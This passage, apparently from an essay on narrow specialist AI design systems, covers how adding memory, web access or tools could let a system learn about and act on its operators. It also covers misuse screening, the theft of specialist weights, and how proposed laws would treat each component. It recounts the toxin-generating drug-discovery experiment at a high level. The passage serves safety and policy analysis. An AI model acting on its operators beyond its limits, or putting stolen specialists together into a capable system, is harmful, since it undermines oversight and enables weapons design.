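| Tool use | It can run its own programs, order prototypes and book tests | The system only delivers answers, and its search stays inside the simulation |
| A general model as coordinator | It can handle unusual jobs without a plan written by people | No module combines broad knowledge with control over the others |

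The changes do more damage in combination. With internet access alone, a frozen specialist might read about its operators during a job, but it would lose that information at the next reset. Memory would let it keep the information, and tool use would let it act on what it learned. Because these changes could each pass review separately, operators should review each proposal together with everything they have already added.

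Safer substitutes can provide most of the commercial benefit. Operators can load a table of prices and standards every week instead of connecting the generator to the web. They can store useful designs in an audited catalogue and enter a customer's preferences in the specification as numbers. To order prototypes, the system can fill in a form for an employee to send. These substitutes are slower, and the invented approval times show why a company might eventually drop them.

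A general coordinator is harder to replace, because reusable plans don't cover unusual jobs. A company that does use one can at least end the model's session once the model has written its plan.

A company could also make these changes harder to introduce. Secondary distillation can remove a specialist's ability to learn, so that adding a memory later achieves less. Operators can limit the specialist to an output vocabulary that cannot express commands. Neither measure prevents a company from replacing the whole module with a general model, which may be the easiest upgrade.

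### When the user is the danger

A perfectly narrow specialist system will design a weapon for anyone who gives it a specification for one. The heat shield in Drexler's hypersonic example could protect an airliner or a missile warhead, and the same equations apply to both.

Urbina and colleagues have already demonstrated this with a narrow drug-discovery system in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). They changed their molecule generator to favor toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and in under six hours it generated 40,000 that met their criteria, including the nerve agent VX. They made none of these molecules, and a list of molecules is not a usable weapon. But the generator produced the list without aims of its own, knowledge of people or access to the outside world.

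Drexler's restrictions make such misuse harder to detect inside the system. A specialist that doesn't know what a part is for can't refuse to design it, and one that forgets every job can't notice that ten innocent-looking orders add up to a missile. Operators therefore have to do the screening in the outer part of the system, with several restrictions:

- **On tasks:** accept only listed types of job, with limits on properties such as temperature, speed and toxicity.
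- **On customers:** verify who they are, and ask for a licence where export law already requires one for the part.
- **On orders over time:** have a person or a separate program compare each customer's jobs. The program needs to know about weapons but shouldn't be able to design anything.
- **On copies:** run specialists on the operator's own computers and send customers only the finished designs.

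Task limits will also block some legitimate work, since spacecraft need heat shields too. None of these restrictions works once somebody has stolen the weights. A thief with thirty specialists could connect them to an openly available general model, which would supply the language, planning and knowledge of people that the operators had kept out of them. Because specialists that are harmless alone might be dangerous together, operators should secure each one according to the risks of the full set. Storing them separately, with different people controlling access, would at least make the full set harder to steal.

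The distilled learner needs the strongest protection, because a thief could teach it anything. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* does not treat this kind of danger as a reason to abandon research on AI built without knowledge of the world, because every approach has the same danger. Once operators have finished teaching their specialists, they could delete the learner, but they could then no longer teach clean reference models for later tests.

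### How laws and proposals define narrow systems

Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes regulating AI systems by how many of three properties they have to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems with one would face rules based on their use. Those with two would need registration, a safety case and independent audits, and those with all three would need approval before training. Aguirre would also cap training at 10²⁷ operations and running speed at 10²⁰ operations a second, and give narrower systems some protection from his proposed strict liability rules.

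A heat-sink specialist would be lightly regulated, while a design system that works unattended all night might count as strong in two properties. A regulator would have to judge the distilled learner by the capabilities it could develop.

The European Union's AI Act sets special duties for general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. For example, under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model of weather or physical systems falls outside this category, even if its training used a great deal of computing power. Drexler's physics specialists would probably fall outside it too, but his chat interface might not.

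American bills have used similar distinctions. BillTrack50's summary of S. 2604, a 2025 Senate bill about military preparations for AGI, contrasts AGI with narrow AI designed for specific domains. It defines AGI by a system's potential to match people at most cognitive tasks, which could include a system that can learn those tasks but hasn't yet been taught them. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes another 2025 bill, under which a federal programme would assess systems that work autonomously for long periods, match people in most domains and might modify themselves to escape control, all traits that a frozen specialist lacks.

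The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Act would ban any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on "advanced" systems, defined as those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, until a new federal department had set rules. After that, companies that build or sell such systems would need a charter.

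The bill also bans systems with any one of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, reports that one trait is the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including deceiving people, modifying the system's own functions and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

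The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, contains no exemption for narrow or engineering systems, and none of these press accounts describes one. Casar did say that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. A narrow system would therefore escape the ban only by falling outside the definitions. For Drexler's components, the likely results are:

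| Component | Likely position under the bill |
|---|---|
| AI system that produces the learner | Banned, because it automates AI research |
| Distilled learner | Banned, because it must be able to improve AI systems to pass its tests |
| Frozen heat-sink specialist | Allowed |
| Chemical-engineering specialist | Banned if it helps to design chemical weapons |
| Complete design system | Unclear; it depends on the planner and the number of fields |

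The compute threshold would rarely affect the specialists. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, so a model with 3 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens needs

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 1.8 × 10²² operations

which is less than a five-hundredth of the threshold. Regulators would get a much larger figure if they also counted the search that produced the learner.

Whether the complete system is covered depends heavily on the wording. A system that surpasses people in thirty engineering fields still can't practise law or run a school, so it may not beat them in "most" domains. But the sponsors' summary uses a lower standard, covering systems that match people across "a broad range" of domains or could easily be modified to do so. A system with thirty fields might meet that standard, and so might a single learner that somebody could teach thirty different fields.

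Under the precursor ban, a company could own a finished specialist but couldn't make one the way Drexler proposes. According to Reason, the ban covers possession as well as development, so the company also couldn't keep the learner to test its specialists. It could still train small specialists from scratch. The ban would also make those specialists more competitive by outlawing today's leading models, which the sponsors describe as able to automate research on smarter AI.

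The bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). In November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" in the next Congress aimed only at recursive self-improvement. Depending on its wording, such a bill could allow most general models but still forbid the Improve operator, on which Drexler's whole method depends. A law that permitted his proposal would have to license that step and control who keeps the learner afterwards.
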